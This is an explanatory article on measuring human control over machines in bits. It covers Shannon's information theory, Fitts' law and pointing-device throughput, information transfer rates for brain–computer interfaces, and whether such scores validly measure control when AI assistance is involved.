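# Measuring User Control in Bits: From Pointing Devices and Brain–Computer Interfaces to AI Assistants

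## What does it mean to measure control in bits?

Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, often measure a user's control over a machine in bits per second. So do the people who build brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands. The unit lets them compare a mouse, a touchscreen keyboard and a cap of electrodes on one scale, although the bodily signals behind them have little in common. The paper *Not Just Pointing* argues for using the unit more widely, because an input technique exists to let a user send information to a computer, and information theory already measures how fast information travels.

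That theory began with telegraphs and telephones. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and asked how fast a line could carry such selections. He deliberately left out what the messages meant, writing that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." It is less clear that a measure of control can ignore meaning, since control has to do with what a person wanted.

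The difficulty was minor while machines added little of their own. Once AI assistants began to write whole pages from a one-line request, a large output no longer implied a large contribution from the user. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives another reason to want a sound measure now: human control can erode through many small, unremarkable transfers to machines, and nobody can track that erosion without quantifying the power people retain.

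### One choice among eight

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. If a user is equally likely to want any of eight buttons on a panel, three yes-or-no questions that each halve the options will identify the right one, so one selection carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Shannon's example was a teletype with 32 symbols, which carries 5 bits per symbol. Because the measure is logarithmic, the bits from successive presses add. Two presses on the panel pick out one of 64 combinations and carry 6 bits, twice as many as one press.

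Most users have favourites, though, and a choice that everyone expected tells the receiver less than a strange one. Surprisal captures this. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually occurred:

surprisal(x) = −log₂ p(x)

*Interactive Inference* (2025), a theoretical paper on human–computer interaction, uses the same formula under the name "self-information". An event with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10. Surprisal depends on the predictor. A word that is unlikely under a crude model may be nearly certain under a better one, which lowers its surprisal even though the writer typed the same letters.

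Entropy is surprisal averaged over everything that might happen, with each possibility weighted by how often it occurs:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If a user is equally likely to want any of eight buttons, the entropy is 3 bits, the maximum for eight options. If the user wants button 1 nine times in ten and the other seven equally often the rest of the time, the entropy falls to about 0.75 bits. The user is still free to press any button, but a receiver who knows this habit learns little from each press on average.

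Shannon's extreme example is a machine that computes the digits of π. Its output has no entropy, so nobody needs a line to transmit it; the recipient can build a second machine and compute the same digits. He also estimated that the structure of English, counting patterns up to about eight letters long, determines roughly half of what people write, and that they choose the other half freely. Prediction software predicts the half that the structure determines.

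### What gets through a faulty connection

So far the machine has recognised every press. Shannon showed that when the machine makes mistakes, subtracting the errors does not give the correct rate. Suppose a source sends 1,000 binary digits per second, zeros and ones equally often, over a line that flips one digit in a hundred. Subtracting the errors would leave 990 bits per second, but the true rate is 919 because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. If the line is so noisy that its output has nothing to do with its input, half of the digits still come out right by luck. Subtracting the errors would then give 500 bits per second, but the true rate is zero, since the recipient could do as well by flipping a coin.

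The right quantity is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. It equals the uncertainty about the input beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the output:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose the user of the eight-button panel wants each button equally often, and the machine recognises 90% of presses correctly, with its errors spread evenly over the seven wrong buttons. Before a press, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about which button the user wants. Afterwards, the button the machine recognised has a 90% chance of being the right one, and the other seven share the remaining 10% equally. This is the same distribution as for the user with a favourite button, so 0.75 bits of uncertainty remain. Each press therefore conveys 2.25 bits, a quarter less than it would without errors.

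Brain–computer interface researchers compute this with a ready-made formula, which Arslan and Sinha (2023), in *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs*, set out and criticise. For M options and accuracy P, the bits per selection are

log₂ M + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(M − 1))

With eight options, this formula gives 3 bits at perfect accuracy, 2.25 at 90%, about 0.6 at 50%, and zero at one in eight, the accuracy of blind guessing. It assumes that users want every option equally often and that every wrong option is equally likely. Neither assumption holds in general. People spelling English words need some letters far more often than others, and a recogniser tends to confuse particular pairs.

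Adding buttons does not indefinitely increase the information a user conveys, either. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Human Performance for Command Selection* reports that the information passing from user to computer levels off as choosing a command gets harder. A menu with 1,024 entries offers 10 bits per selection in theory, but how much its users actually convey has to be measured experimentally.

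Mutual information depends on how people happen to use a device. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case, the largest mutual information that the channel allows over all ways of using it:

C = max I(X; Y), taken over all input distributions p(x)

On the panel with evenly spread errors, pressing all buttons equally often sends the most information, so capacity is the same 2.25 bits. Suppose instead that the machine reads six buttons perfectly but cannot distinguish the seventh from the eighth and picks between them at random. Someone who uses all eight equally often sends 2.75 bits per press. Someone who stops using the eighth button and uses the other seven equally often sends log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits per press, which is the capacity.

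Shannon proved that a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below a channel's capacity, and that no code can do so above it. The code usually adds delay. *Modelling Noise-Resilient Single-Switch Scanning Systems* (2017) applies the theorem to writing systems for people who can operate only one switch. The input is the words a user intends to write, and the output is the words that appear. Fewer errors generally require longer sequences, so each word takes longer to write.

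### From intention to outcome

The single-switch example starts from what the user intends, while the button examples mostly started from the press. The difference matters once a machine does more than register presses, and it helps to lay out the whole chain:

intention → user's action → machine's interpretation → outcome

Suppose a person who wants the kitchen light on presses a button, the controller identifies which button was pressed, and a lamp comes on. Arslan and Sinha distinguish two levels of performance in such a chain. User-level performance is how well the person's intent matches the signal the device reads, here the button press. System-level performance is how quickly and accurately the device identifies the target from that signal. *First Contact* (2022), a paper on interfaces that adapt to their users, covers the later part of the chain, in which the user's command leads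 the interface to act and the action leads to a new state of the world. In that paper, the information transmitted is the mutual information between the command and the new state, given the previous state.

A machine that relays a user's input can also alter it. In the textbook chapter *Introduction to interaction*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) point out that an AI system can pursue its own objective, as when it changes a character it has flagged as a typo. They hold that neither the human nor the computer alone accounts for what happens between them.

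The data-processing inequality limits what any such machine can do. It states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If each link in the chain depends only on the link before it, the machine's interpretation carries at most as much information about the user's intention as the user's action does, and the outcome carries at most as much as the interpretation. Software therefore cannot recover a distinction that the user's action failed to make.

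Autocorrect makes text more accurate, but accuracy can rise without any information passing from the user to the device. For the user who wants button 1 nine times in ten, a device that ignores the buttons and always selects button 1 is right 90% of the time. With eight options, the standard formula converts that accuracy to 2.25 bits per selection, but the true mutual information between what the user wants and what the device does is zero, because the device does the same thing whatever the user wants. The formula fails here because it assumes that all options are equally popular, and a good predictor gains accuracy precisely when they are not.

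The theorem applies only if all the machine's information about the user's intention comes through the user's action. An assistant that has also read the user's calendar has a second source, so it may have more information about what the user wants than the latest command provides. The theorem also doesn't limit an assistant's skill. An assistant can turn three words into a competent legal letter full of detail the user could not have supplied. That detail is information in Shannon's sense, but it is not information about the user's intention.

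### Three meanings of "control"

"Control" can refer to how much signal a person sends, how much their actions can change, or whether they get what they wanted. With a good mouse, the three rise and fall together, which may be why a single number has been used for all of them. They separate when the wiring changes. For example, a panel might have eight buttons, each labelled with one of eight lamps, and a user who always presses the button for the lamp they want. If the buttons were rewired to different lamps, the user would send the same signal but no longer get the lamp they wanted.

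| Wiring and user | Signal in each press | What presses can change | Chance of the wanted lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button lights its own lamp; all lamps equally wanted | 3 bits | 3 bits | 100% |
| Each button lights the next lamp along; all lamps equally wanted | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0% |
| Every button lights lamp 1; all lamps equally wanted | 3 bits | 0 bits | 12.5% |
| Every button lights lamp 1; user wants lamp 1 nine times in ten | 0.75 bits | 0 bits | 90% |

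The second panel conveys full information about which lamp the user wants, but it is useless at least until the user notices the shift and starts pressing the neighbouring button. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that relabelling which goal leads to which outcome does not change the mutual information between goals and events, yet can reduce the chance of attaining each goal to zero. The last panel is the reverse case. Its user is usually satisfied but has no influence, so when they want lamp 5, no button will light it. This is closer to what a well-trained assistant might offer.

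The middle column also has bit-based measures. *An information-theoretic account of human–computer interaction* (Trendafilov, 2017) proposes empowerment, the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states of the world, as a task-independent measure of control. That independence is convenient, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also demonstrate that an interface can score very high by offering influence over things irrelevant to all of the user's possible goals.

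### Does the number fit its name?

Psychologists met a similar problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is named after, and the classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). An employer who uses a block-stacking test to predict job performance can check the predictions against how well people do the job. Construct validity becomes necessary when no external measure fully defines the quality being tested, which seems to be the case for control over a machine.

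Validity differs from reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar results when someone repeats the measurement. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate poor reliability with a New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. They illustrate poor validity with American health programmes that tried to find the patients with the greatest care needs by predicting the cost of their care. Cost also depends on access to care, so even an exact cost figure can be a poor measure of need. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, so the programmes under-selected them.

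A bit rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose a laboratory compares two mice by having the same people click the same targets on the same computer. If the better mouse wins again the next week, the score is reliable, and because everything else stayed constant, the difference between the scores reflects the mice. Now suppose the laboratory adds software that guesses the target and pulls the cursor towards it. The score rises and may be just as reliable. It is still a valid measure of how quickly the person and software together reach a known target, but it no longer measures only the person's control because it also includes the software's skill, much as the cost of care included the effect of access to care. A score's validity depends on how it is interpreted, so the same number can be valid for choosing a mouse and misleading for judging an assistant.

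*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) raises the same concern about experiments that give people AI tools. The tools can change the task, and a trial with weak construct validity may show higher scores without showing that anyone became more capable.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists kinds of evidence that would help validate evaluations of AI agents, and they also apply to measures of control. A valid score should cover the whole concept, which a count of signal sent does not. It should agree with related measures, such as whether users can redirect an assistant that has misread them. It should also stay the same when something unrelated changes. If a user's control score doubles because the company installed a better language model, while the user acts exactly as before and can change no more than before, the score is tracking the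 model rather than the user's control.

A good measure is still possible. Cronbach and Meehl offer the thermometer as an encouraging example. A column of mercury does not look much like hotness, and at first the only evidence for it was that its readings roughly agreed with what people felt. People came to trust it because observers agreed on its readings, because melting points came out regular, and eventually because the kinetic theory of heat explained why it worked. Bits have the unusual advantage of starting with a theory, but Shannon's theory explains communication. Whether it also explains control depends on the scores in cases where people plainly have or lack control. The most demanding of those cases involve meaningful human control, in which the outcome responds to relevant human reasons and a person who understands the system can bear responsibility for it.

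## How does a pointing test turn speed and accuracy into bits per second?

Throughput, the score that laboratories give to mice and other pointing devices, goes back to experiments in which students tapped metal plates with a stylus. In *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Fitts asked whether the human arm has a limited capacity for information, as a telephone line does. Earlier results conflicted, with some experimenters finding that long movements take more time than short ones and others finding that distance made almost no difference.

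Fitts suspected that precision explained the conflict. Distance had mattered when people had to stop at an exact point, but hardly at all when they could stop anywhere. He therefore treated each movement as a choice among all the distances the arm could have travelled. A narrower target means there are more distances to tell apart, so specifying one takes more bits.

### Tapping plates

Fitts had sixteen right-handed men tap two plates alternately in 15-second trials, scoring as many hits as they could but putting accuracy before speed. He varied the width of the plates from a quarter of an inch to 2 inches, and the distance between their centres from 2 to 16 inches. He scored the difficulty of each combination as log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance and W the width. He doubled the distance because he assumed, somewhat arbitrarily by his own account, that the arm might overshoot by as much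 as the whole distance. With plates 1 inch wide and centres 8 inches apart, a movement could then end in any of 16 one-inch slots, which makes 4 bits. Fitts divided those 4 bits by the 0.357 seconds the men took per tap, which gave 11.2 bits per second.

The time per tap rose fourfold, from 0.18 to 0.73 seconds, as the difficulty rose from 1 bit to 7. The rate changed much less, staying between 10.3 and 11.5 bits per second in the eight best conditions and falling far below that, to 5.6, only when the plates were so wide and close that their edges touched. Moving washers between pegs and pins between holes gave broadly similar rates. A stylus sixteen times heavier hardly slowed the men down, so Fitts concluded that the limit was how fast the nervous system can organise a movement, not how strong the muscles are.

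### From plates to an international standard

Fitts took his idea from Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy line, C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the line's bandwidth, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. He treated distance as the signal and target width as the noise. But as MacKenzie (2018), in *Fitts' Law*, explains, he worked from an approximation that holds only when the signal is much stronger than the noise, and some of his plates were as wide as the distance between them. In 1989 MacKenzie, a computer scientist in Toronto, went back to Shannon's original form, which gives the index of difficulty that the standard test now uses:

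index of difficulty = log₂(D/W + 1)

For the plates 1 inch wide and 8 inches apart, this gives 3.17 bits instead of 4. The rate drops from 11.2 to 8.9 bits per second, although the men's taps are the same.

Designers also use Fitts' law to predict how long a click will take. For that purpose it is a straight line:

movement time = a + b × index of difficulty

Researchers find a and b by fitting the line to measured times. The slope b is the extra time each bit adds, and a is the time that does not depend on difficulty, such as the time to press a button. Even with Fitts's original index, the line accounts for about 97% of the variation in his average tapping times.

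A device's score is the difficulty of the pointing task divided by the time it takes. People land in a tight cluster on a large, close target and often miss a tiny one, so researchers calculate the difficulty from an effective width, based on where people actually land, instead of the width on the screen. If the landing points have a standard deviation of σ, the effective width is 4.133σ. The constant comes from the entropy of a normal distribution, log₂(√(2πe) σ), since √(2πe) is about 4.133. About 96% of a normal distribution falls within that width, so the effective width equals the real one for someone who misses 4% of the time. It is smaller for someone more accurate, who is therefore scored as if the target were smaller.

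The International Organization for Standardization built its test for pointing devices, ISO 9241-9, around this method, and later renumbered it ISO 9241-411. In the two-dimensional version, targets form a ring on the screen, and the user clicks back and forth across it as one target after another lights up. For each unbroken run of clicks, the tester computes

throughput = log₂(D/(4.133σ) + 1) / movement time

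and then averages over runs and people. MacKenzie recommends using the distance people really moved for D, because otherwise they could raise their score by stopping short.

Suppose someone clicks targets 512 pixels apart, taking 0.9 seconds each time, and the clicks scatter with a standard deviation of 7.74 pixels. The effective width is 32 pixels, so the difficulty is log₂(512/32 + 1) = log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. Dividing by 0.9 seconds gives a throughput of about 4.5 bits per second.

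The 4.09 bits count all 17 places where a movement of that precision could have ended, including places where there was nothing to click. The resulting rate doesn't measure how quickly the computer gets information about what the user wants. The testing software picked each target, so the correct answer was already stored in the computer. Even if the user had chosen freely among eight equally likely targets, each click would have provided at most 3 bits of information about that choice.

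### What the devices score

Before the standard, published scores for the mouse could hardly be compared. In *Towards a Standard for Pointing Device Evaluation*, Soukoreff and MacKenzie (2004) reviewed 24 studies and found scores for ordinary mouse pointing that ranged from 2.55 to 12.5 bits per second, partly because researchers had used different formulas. When four research groups followed the standard, their mouse scores all fell between 3.7 and 4.9.

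Weaker devices score lower, as they should. In *ISO 9241-9 Evaluation of Video Game Controllers*, Natapov, Castellucci and MacKenzie (2009) compared a mouse with two Nintendo controllers. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026) gave the test to 48 people wearing a commercial headband. They also collected results for cursors controlled by EEG, the brain's electrical activity at the scalp.

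| Device | Throughput (bits per second) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Finger on a phone screen | 6.9 | MacKenzie |
| Mouse, studies following the standard | 3.7–4.9 | Soukoreff and MacKenzie |
| Wii Remote | 2.6 | Natapov and colleagues |
| Game controller with analogue stick | 1.5 | Natapov and colleagues |
| Lip | about 1 | MacKenzie |
| EEG responses to images on a screen | 0.82 | Pino and colleagues |
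| Brainfingers headband | 0.35–0.43 | Pino and colleagues |
| EEG cursor, earlier study | 0.18 | Pino and colleagues |

The makers of the Brainfingers headband sell it as a brain–computer interface, but its users clicked by tensing the jaw and steered with the forehead muscles and the eyes, so we can learn little from its score about pointing with brain activity alone. Each selection with the headband took between 8 and 19 seconds on average, compared with about one second or less with the mouse. Everyone used the mouse first. They had only about an hour's training with the headband and might have improved with more practice. The mouse scored 6.03 bits per second in the one-dimensional test and 5.17 in the two-dimensional one, both above the usual range, so even with a standard it is safer to compare devices within a study than across studies.

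### Is one number enough?

The two common ways to calculate throughput can give different results. Many older studies fitted the straight line and took 1/b, the inverse of its slope. The ISO method divides difficulty by time and averages the results. In theory, the two match only if the intercept, a, is zero.

Zhai (2002), in *On the Validity of Throughput as a Characteristic of Computer Input*, objected that the ISO figure depends on which targets the tester chooses. Three studies of pointing devices had used targets with average difficulties of 2.4, 3.3 and 4.2 bits. A device with a = 0.2 seconds and b = 0.125 seconds per bit, values that Zhai treats as typical, would score 4.8 bits per second on the easiest set and 5.8 on the hardest, because the fixed delay, a, takes up a larger share of a short movement. Zhai recommended reporting a, b and the error rate separately. He also questioned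 the effective width because he could find no experiment showing that errors trade off against target size in the way the formula assumes.

Soukoreff and MacKenzie replied that the slope leaves out the fixed delay, a. If one device takes half a second longer than another on every target, the two have the same slope even though the slower one is worse. When Soukoreff and MacKenzie recalculated Fitts's results, the light and heavy styluses were nearly equal by the averaging method, at 8.97 and 8.64 bits per second, and further apart by the slope, at 8.20 and 7.20. They added that a well-run experiment should not produce a large a.

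The two methods can give very different results. In Pino and colleagues' one-dimensional test, the mouse scored 6.03 bits per second by averaging, but the fitted slope of 0.09 seconds per bit implies about 11. The slope was unreliable because the mouse was so quick that difficulty barely changed the times. In the two-dimensional test, the methods gave 5.2 and 5.3. Averaging seems the better way to rank devices on the same targets, and Zhai accepts that such comparisons are valid within a study. His objection still applies to treating 4.5 bits per second as a fixed property of a mouse.

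Both methods also give little information about the mistakes people make. Dastgheib and Pourmahdian (2026), in *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing*, had 69 people use an ordinary mouse cursor and one that imitated an eye tracker, with added lag and jitter. The imitation eye tracker selected whatever the cursor rested on for half a second. Its throughput was 9% lower, at 4.73 against 5.17 bits per second, but its error rate was 19.1% against 1.8%. Nearly all of the extra errors were selections the user had not meant to make, so the 9% difference understates the loss of control.

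### Is the link to Shannon more than an analogy?

Fitts borrowed Shannon's formula without saying what the message, sender and receiver were. Gori and Rioul (2018), in *A Kinematic Information-Theoretic Transmission Scheme for Goal-Directed Movements*, call the connection a "vague analogy". Fitts seems to have wavered. In a 1953 paper quoted by Soukoreff and MacKenzie, he compared the person to an information source, not a transmission channel.

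Gori, Rioul and Guiard (2018), in *Speed-accuracy tradeoff of aimed movement*, replaced the analogy with a derivation. In lecture slides, Beaudoin Lafon (2023) gives a simple version that treats aiming as choosing a target. If targets of width W sit side by side and their centres span the distance D, there are D/W + 1 of them. If the person is equally likely to aim at any of them, the choice has an entropy of log₂(D/W + 1) bits, which equals the index of difficulty. This is the entropy of the choice before any information has been transmitted.

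We can then treat the person's motor system as a noisy channel. If the hand never lands more than half a target's width from where the person aimed, every landing point identifies the intended target. The index of difficulty is then also the channel's zero-error capacity, the most information it can carry without error. If the hand misses a fraction ε of the time, the channel's capacity falls to (1 − ε) times the index of difficulty.

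This derivation supports the index of difficulty better than it supports throughput. Gori, Rioul and Guiard argue that because a capacity is a limit, only people's shortest movement times are relevant to it. Throughput averages good and bad attempts, so it measures typical performance.

The derivation also leaves out how people watch the cursor and correct its course. Gori and Rioul added this feedback in a second model, which they checked against recordings from two earlier experiments. When someone repeats the same movement many times, the spread in hand position across repetitions first grows as the hand covers most of the distance, then shrinks as it homes in on the target. In the homing phase, the person sends corrections through a noisy motor system while seeing their effect. Under those conditions, the spread can shrink exponentially at best. With a capacity of 5 bits per second, for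 example, it could halve every fifth of a second.

In the recordings, this capacity stayed roughly constant whether the experimenters asked for speed or precision. In *A feedback information-theoretic transmission scheme (FITTS)* (2020), a later version of the model, the first phase also has a constant duration. Greater accuracy therefore requires a longer second phase, and Fitts' law follows for movements that demand high precision. The model describes a real communication channel, but that channel runs within the person, from what they see of their error to where the hand ends up, rather than from the user's intentions to the computer.

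### How much can a body convey?

A sound measure of aiming could still miss much of what people can do with their bodies. Fitts pointed out that the arm in his experiments produced information only about distance, whereas a person using all their fingers could produce one bit per finger with each response.

In *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More*, Roos, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2011) tried to measure the rest. They recorded a professional dancer performing several sequences twice each, using 37 markers on her body and 120 frames per second. They reasoned that she controlled whatever she could repeat, and that the differences between performances were noise. Within each recording, they predicted every frame from the two before it, so that steady motion would not count. They then aligned the two performances in time and calculated the mutual information between the parts they had failed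 to predict. The lowest result was 640 bits per second, for a slow adagio, and the highest was 1,653, for a sequence of large leaps. Pairs of unrelated sequences scored close to zero or below, as expected.

These figures are hundreds of times higher than those for a mouse, but they come from heavily processed recordings of a single dancer. The researchers removed only the simplest kind of overlap between markers, so they may have counted some information more than once. The jolt of landing may also repeat from one performance to the next without the dancer choosing it. But aligning the recordings removed information in her timing that would have raised the score.

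A larger problem is that the result isn't a rate of communication, since a dancer who repeats a rehearsed routine is not composing new messages at 1,653 bits per second. The study gives good reason to think that a mouse uses only a small part of what bodies can do, but it doesn't show that a better sensor would let someone instruct a computer hundreds of times faster.

### When software helps with the aim

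In the earlier example, the user clicks targets 512 pixels away in 0.9 seconds. If software now snaps the cursor towards the target, σ might fall from 7.74 pixels to 1 while the hand moves exactly as before. The effective width would then shrink to 4.1 pixels, the difficulty would rise to 6.96 bits, and the throughput would rise by 70%, to about 7.7 bits per second. If the software snapped every click to the exact centre, σ would be zero and the throughput infinite.

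The computer also receives no more information about what the user wants. With eight targets to choose from, a click still conveys at most 3 bits. The software has added precision that the task did not require, and the effective width includes that precision as if it came from the user.

The rule from Gori, Rioul and Guiard is harder to inflate in this way. With targets 32 pixels wide, the unassisted user misses about 4% of them and scores 0.96 × 4.09, or 3.92 bits per movement. Snapping can remove the misses, but that only raises the score to 4.09 bits. Landing closer to the centre than necessary does not raise the score, because the rule uses the width of the target on the screen.

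Most real pointing aids also change how the hand has to move. *Intermittent Control as a Model of Mouse Movements* (Álvarez Martín, Gollee and colleagues, 2021) surveys earlier attempts to "beat" Fitts' law by bringing targets closer, making them larger, or both, which is easy on a screen but hard with metal plates. Some interfaces enlarge a target as the cursor approaches. The bubble cursor instead expands its own active area until it reaches the nearest target. A sticky target slows the cursor as it crosses, which gives the hand more room to stop. Semantic pointing extends this idea by giving every object both a visual size and a motor size, which is how far the hand can move while the cursor stays on the object. An important button can therefore look small and still be easy to hit. In experiments, movement times followed the motor size.

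With aids like these, throughput depends on whether the tester uses the button's size on the screen or its effective size for the hand. Suppose the cursor moves at half speed over a 32-pixel button, making the button about 64 pixels wide for the hand. The difficulty is 4.09 bits on the screen but only about 3.2 bits for the hand. If the time per click falls from 0.9 to 0.7 seconds, throughput is 5.8 bits per second using the screen size and about 4.6 using the hand size, which is about the same as without the aid. The first figure is useful to a designer who wants to know how quickly people can hit the buttons they see, while the second is closer to what the person contributed. A tester can report both by recording the movements of the hand and the cursor, but not from the cursor's final position alone.

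A good score on the ring of targets may not carry over to other screens either. These aids use the empty space around a target, and a spreadsheet has none because its cells touch. It also helps to check that the aid was running. Dastgheib and Pourmahdian planned to test enlarged targets for mouse users, but a software fault kept the targets from growing, even in sessions where the program issued the command to enlarge them.

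An AI copilot that guesses where a cursor is heading can make it hard to tell how much the user contributed, as snapping does. One remedy is to ignore precision and count only the information in the choice among the available targets, which is how brain–computer interface researchers usually calculate an information transfer rate.

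## How do brain–computer interfaces count bits, and what do the records mean?

One of the oldest brain–computer interfaces is a speller that shows 36 letters and other symbols in a six-by-six grid. The rows and columns flash in turn while the user watches one symbol, and electrodes on the scalp pick up a brain response called the P300 about 300 milliseconds after that symbol flashes. The user doesn't point at anything, so there is no distance or target width to measure, but researchers can still record the number of symbols, how often the computer selects the right one, and how long each selection takes. The information transfer rate (ITR) combines these three numbers into bits per second or per minute. The American neurologist Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues popularised it from 1998 onwards, and it is still the field's standard score.

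### Where the formula comes from

The ITR is mutual information with some simplifying assumptions. Let X be the symbol the user wants and Y the symbol the computer selects. Mutual information is the same whichever end one starts from, so we can write it as

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose the user wants each of M symbols equally often. The computer is right with probability P and spreads its errors evenly over the other M − 1 symbols. Overall, the computer then selects every symbol equally often too, so H(Y) is log₂ M. For someone who knows which symbol the user wanted, the remaining uncertainty about the computer's selection is

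H(Y | X) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(M − 1))

Subtracting this from log₂ M gives the standard formula for the bits per selection, and dividing by the time per selection, T, gives the ITR. With 36 symbols and 90% accuracy, log₂ M is 5.17 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.98 bits, so each selection conveys 4.19 bits. At one selection every two seconds, the ITR is 2.1 bits per second.

Ingel and Vicente (2021), in *Information Bottleneck as Optimisation Method for SSVEP-Based BCI*, warn that the formula's assumptions often fail, and that it can then give the wrong amount of information. The formula assumes that all options are chosen equally often, that errors are spread evenly, that each selection is independent of the others, and that correcting a mistake takes no time or effort.

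Wolpaw's formula usually overstates the information conveyed when users choose some options more often than others, because a predictable choice conveys less. A worse problem is that the option the user wants may not be on the list. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, discuss systems that decode whole words from brain activity, often with vocabularies of only 50 to 250 words. In their example, a user wants each of 1,000 words equally often. One system decodes 50 of the words without error, while another covers all 1,000 but is right only half the time. Wolpaw's formula gives the small system 5.64 bits per word and the large one 3.98, even though the small system can't produce 95% of the words the user wants. Jayalath and colleagues therefore multiply the information per supported word by the probability that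 the system supports the word the user wants. This lowers the small system's score to 0.28 bits and leaves the large one's at 3.98.

Uneven errors have the opposite effect, because a near miss still narrows down which option the user wanted. In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) used a brain implant to click on squares in a grid. Of his 111 clicks outside the target, 107 landed less than half a square away from it. If a device with 36 squares is 90% accurate and its errors fall only on the four neighbouring squares, each selection conveys about 4.5 bits, compared with 4.19 if the errors were spread evenly over the other 35. Arslan and Sinha recalculated the rates for two public sets of EEG data and found that uneven errors made more difference than unequal use of the options.

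When people write in a real language, their letter choices aren't independent, because the earlier letters make some next letters much more likely than others. A language model can use this to predict letters, which makes it harder to decide whether the bits in the score come from the user or the model.

Instead of assuming that all errors are equally likely, researchers could measure how often the computer confuses each pair of symbols, but they rarely have enough data. Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, note that a 36-symbol speller has 1,296 combinations of wanted and selected symbols. The P300 studies they reviewed averaged about 30 selections, fewer than one per symbol. Wolpaw's formula needs only one accuracy figure, so Thompson and colleagues still recommend it where data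 are scarce. They recommend full mutual information where researchers expect strong biases and have enough data to measure them.

### The cost of a wrong letter

The remaining assumption, that correcting an error takes no time, matters most to someone trying to write. After a wrong letter, the user has to select a delete key and then try again, and either selection may also go wrong.

The achieved bit rate includes this cost. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, compute it by subtracting the number of wrong selections from the number of correct ones, multiplying by log₂(M − 1), and dividing by the time taken. The 1 comes off because one key has to serve for deleting and can't carry text. If there are more wrong selections than correct ones, the score is zero. For a device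 with accuracy P, the result is on average

achieved bit rate = (2P − 1) × log₂(M − 1) / T

The factor 2P − 1 is the user's average progress per selection. A correct selection moves the text one step forward, by adding the right letter or deleting a wrong one, and a wrong selection moves it one step back. At 90% accuracy, the user advances 0.8 steps per selection and needs 1.25 selections for each finished letter. At 50%, the user makes no progress on average.

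| Accuracy with 36 targets | ITR (bits per selection) | Achieved (bits per selection) | Selections per finished letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.17 | 5.13 | 1 |
| 90% | 4.19 | 4.10 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 3.42 | 3.08 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 2.75 | 2.05 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2.15 | 1.03 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0 | no limit |

The achieved rate never exceeds the ITR. Plotted against accuracy, it is a straight line that touches the ITR curve at one point, where accuracy is (M − 1)/M, or 97.2% for 36 targets. The choice of formula therefore hardly matters for a very accurate device, but it can determine whether a poor device appears to work at all.

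Each selection at 50% accuracy still carries 1.6 bits, though. If errors are spread evenly over the 35 wrong symbols, the user could keep selecting the same letter until the computer had registered some symbol twice. This would take just under four selections on average, and the repeated symbol would be correct about 93% of the time. The ITR is the information a user could send with a good enough code, and a keyboard with a delete key is a bad code for such an unreliable channel.

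The utility metric, a related score that Dal Seno, Matteucci and Mainardi proposed in 2010, divides the expected benefit of a selection by the expected time it takes. When users correct every error with a delete key, it reduces to the achieved bit rate. It also covers designs where each letter takes two menu choices, so a choice is worth half a letter, or where the software offers whole words, so a choice may be worth several letters. It is therefore a good measure of how useful a system is, but software alone can raise the score.

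Thompson and colleagues compared these scores with how fast people wrote. They used 75 sentences from an experiment in which 22 people, nine of them with ALS, copied text with a P300 speller and corrected their mistakes. The ITR overestimated their speed, especially when accuracy was low. The utility metric matched their actual speed for all but two sentences, in which the user typed several more letters before noticing a mistake.

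### Clicking with an implant

Brain implants can let people move a cursor instead of choosing from a flashing grid. Pandarinath and colleagues worked with three people, two with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, who had small arrays of electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. Software translated the activity there into cursor movements and, for two of the three, clicks. To measure the achieved bit rate, the researchers lit up random squares in a 6 × 6 grid, one at a time, and asked the participant to select each as quickly as possible.

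Participants T5, T6 and T7 averaged 3.7, 2.2 and 1.4 bits per second. In the earlier studies that Pandarinath and colleagues surveyed, people with motor impairments who used EEG spellers reached at most 0.6 bits per second. The researchers wanted to measure peak performance, so they recalibrated the system before each set of measurements. It might perform less well over a whole day without recalibration.

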